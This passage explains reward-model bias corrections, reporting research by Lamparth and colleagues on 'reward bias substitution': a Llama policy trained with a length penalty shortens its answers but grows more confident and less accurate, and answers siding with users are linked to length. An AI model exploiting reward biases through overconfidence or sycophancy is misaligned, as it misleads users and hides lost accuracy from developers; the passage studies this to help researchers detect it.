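A correction can also look right on average but be wrong for individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer ones, and the accuracy of the answers one model selected fell by 3.6 points.

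A warmth correction could fail in the same way. Answers about grief are usually warmer than answers about code, so a developer who measured warmth across all prompts together could remove the difference between topics but leave a bias among answers to the same person.

### When training exploits a different bias

Removing one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for length:

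score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

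The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain the change as a shift from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Hedges take up words, and this reward model already scored them down. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out the facts, so overconfidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy.

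Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it can be linked to answer length. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, and the answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement in some settings.

Ordinary benchmarks can't detect substitution because they score a fixed set of answers, while a trained policy produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four imaginary starting policies. The reward model, the correction and every benchmark result are identical in all four cases. After training, one policy improves, another improves but gains a new bias, the third only trades one bias for another, and the last gets worse through overcorrection. Even a benchmark that scored each of its answers by true quality couldn't tell these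 cases apart.

A review of 30 published corrections found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed better results after training or best-of-N selection, but didn't report whether other unwanted features had increased.

To rule out substitution, researchers need to use the original and corrected reward models in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then compare the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Even then, researchers can rule out substitution only among the features they measure.

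When correcting for warmth, the most important of these measurements is how often the policy agrees with false claims. A policy no longer rewarded for friendly wording could keep agreeing with mistaken users in a cooler tone and still pass a test that counted only compliments and exclamation marks.
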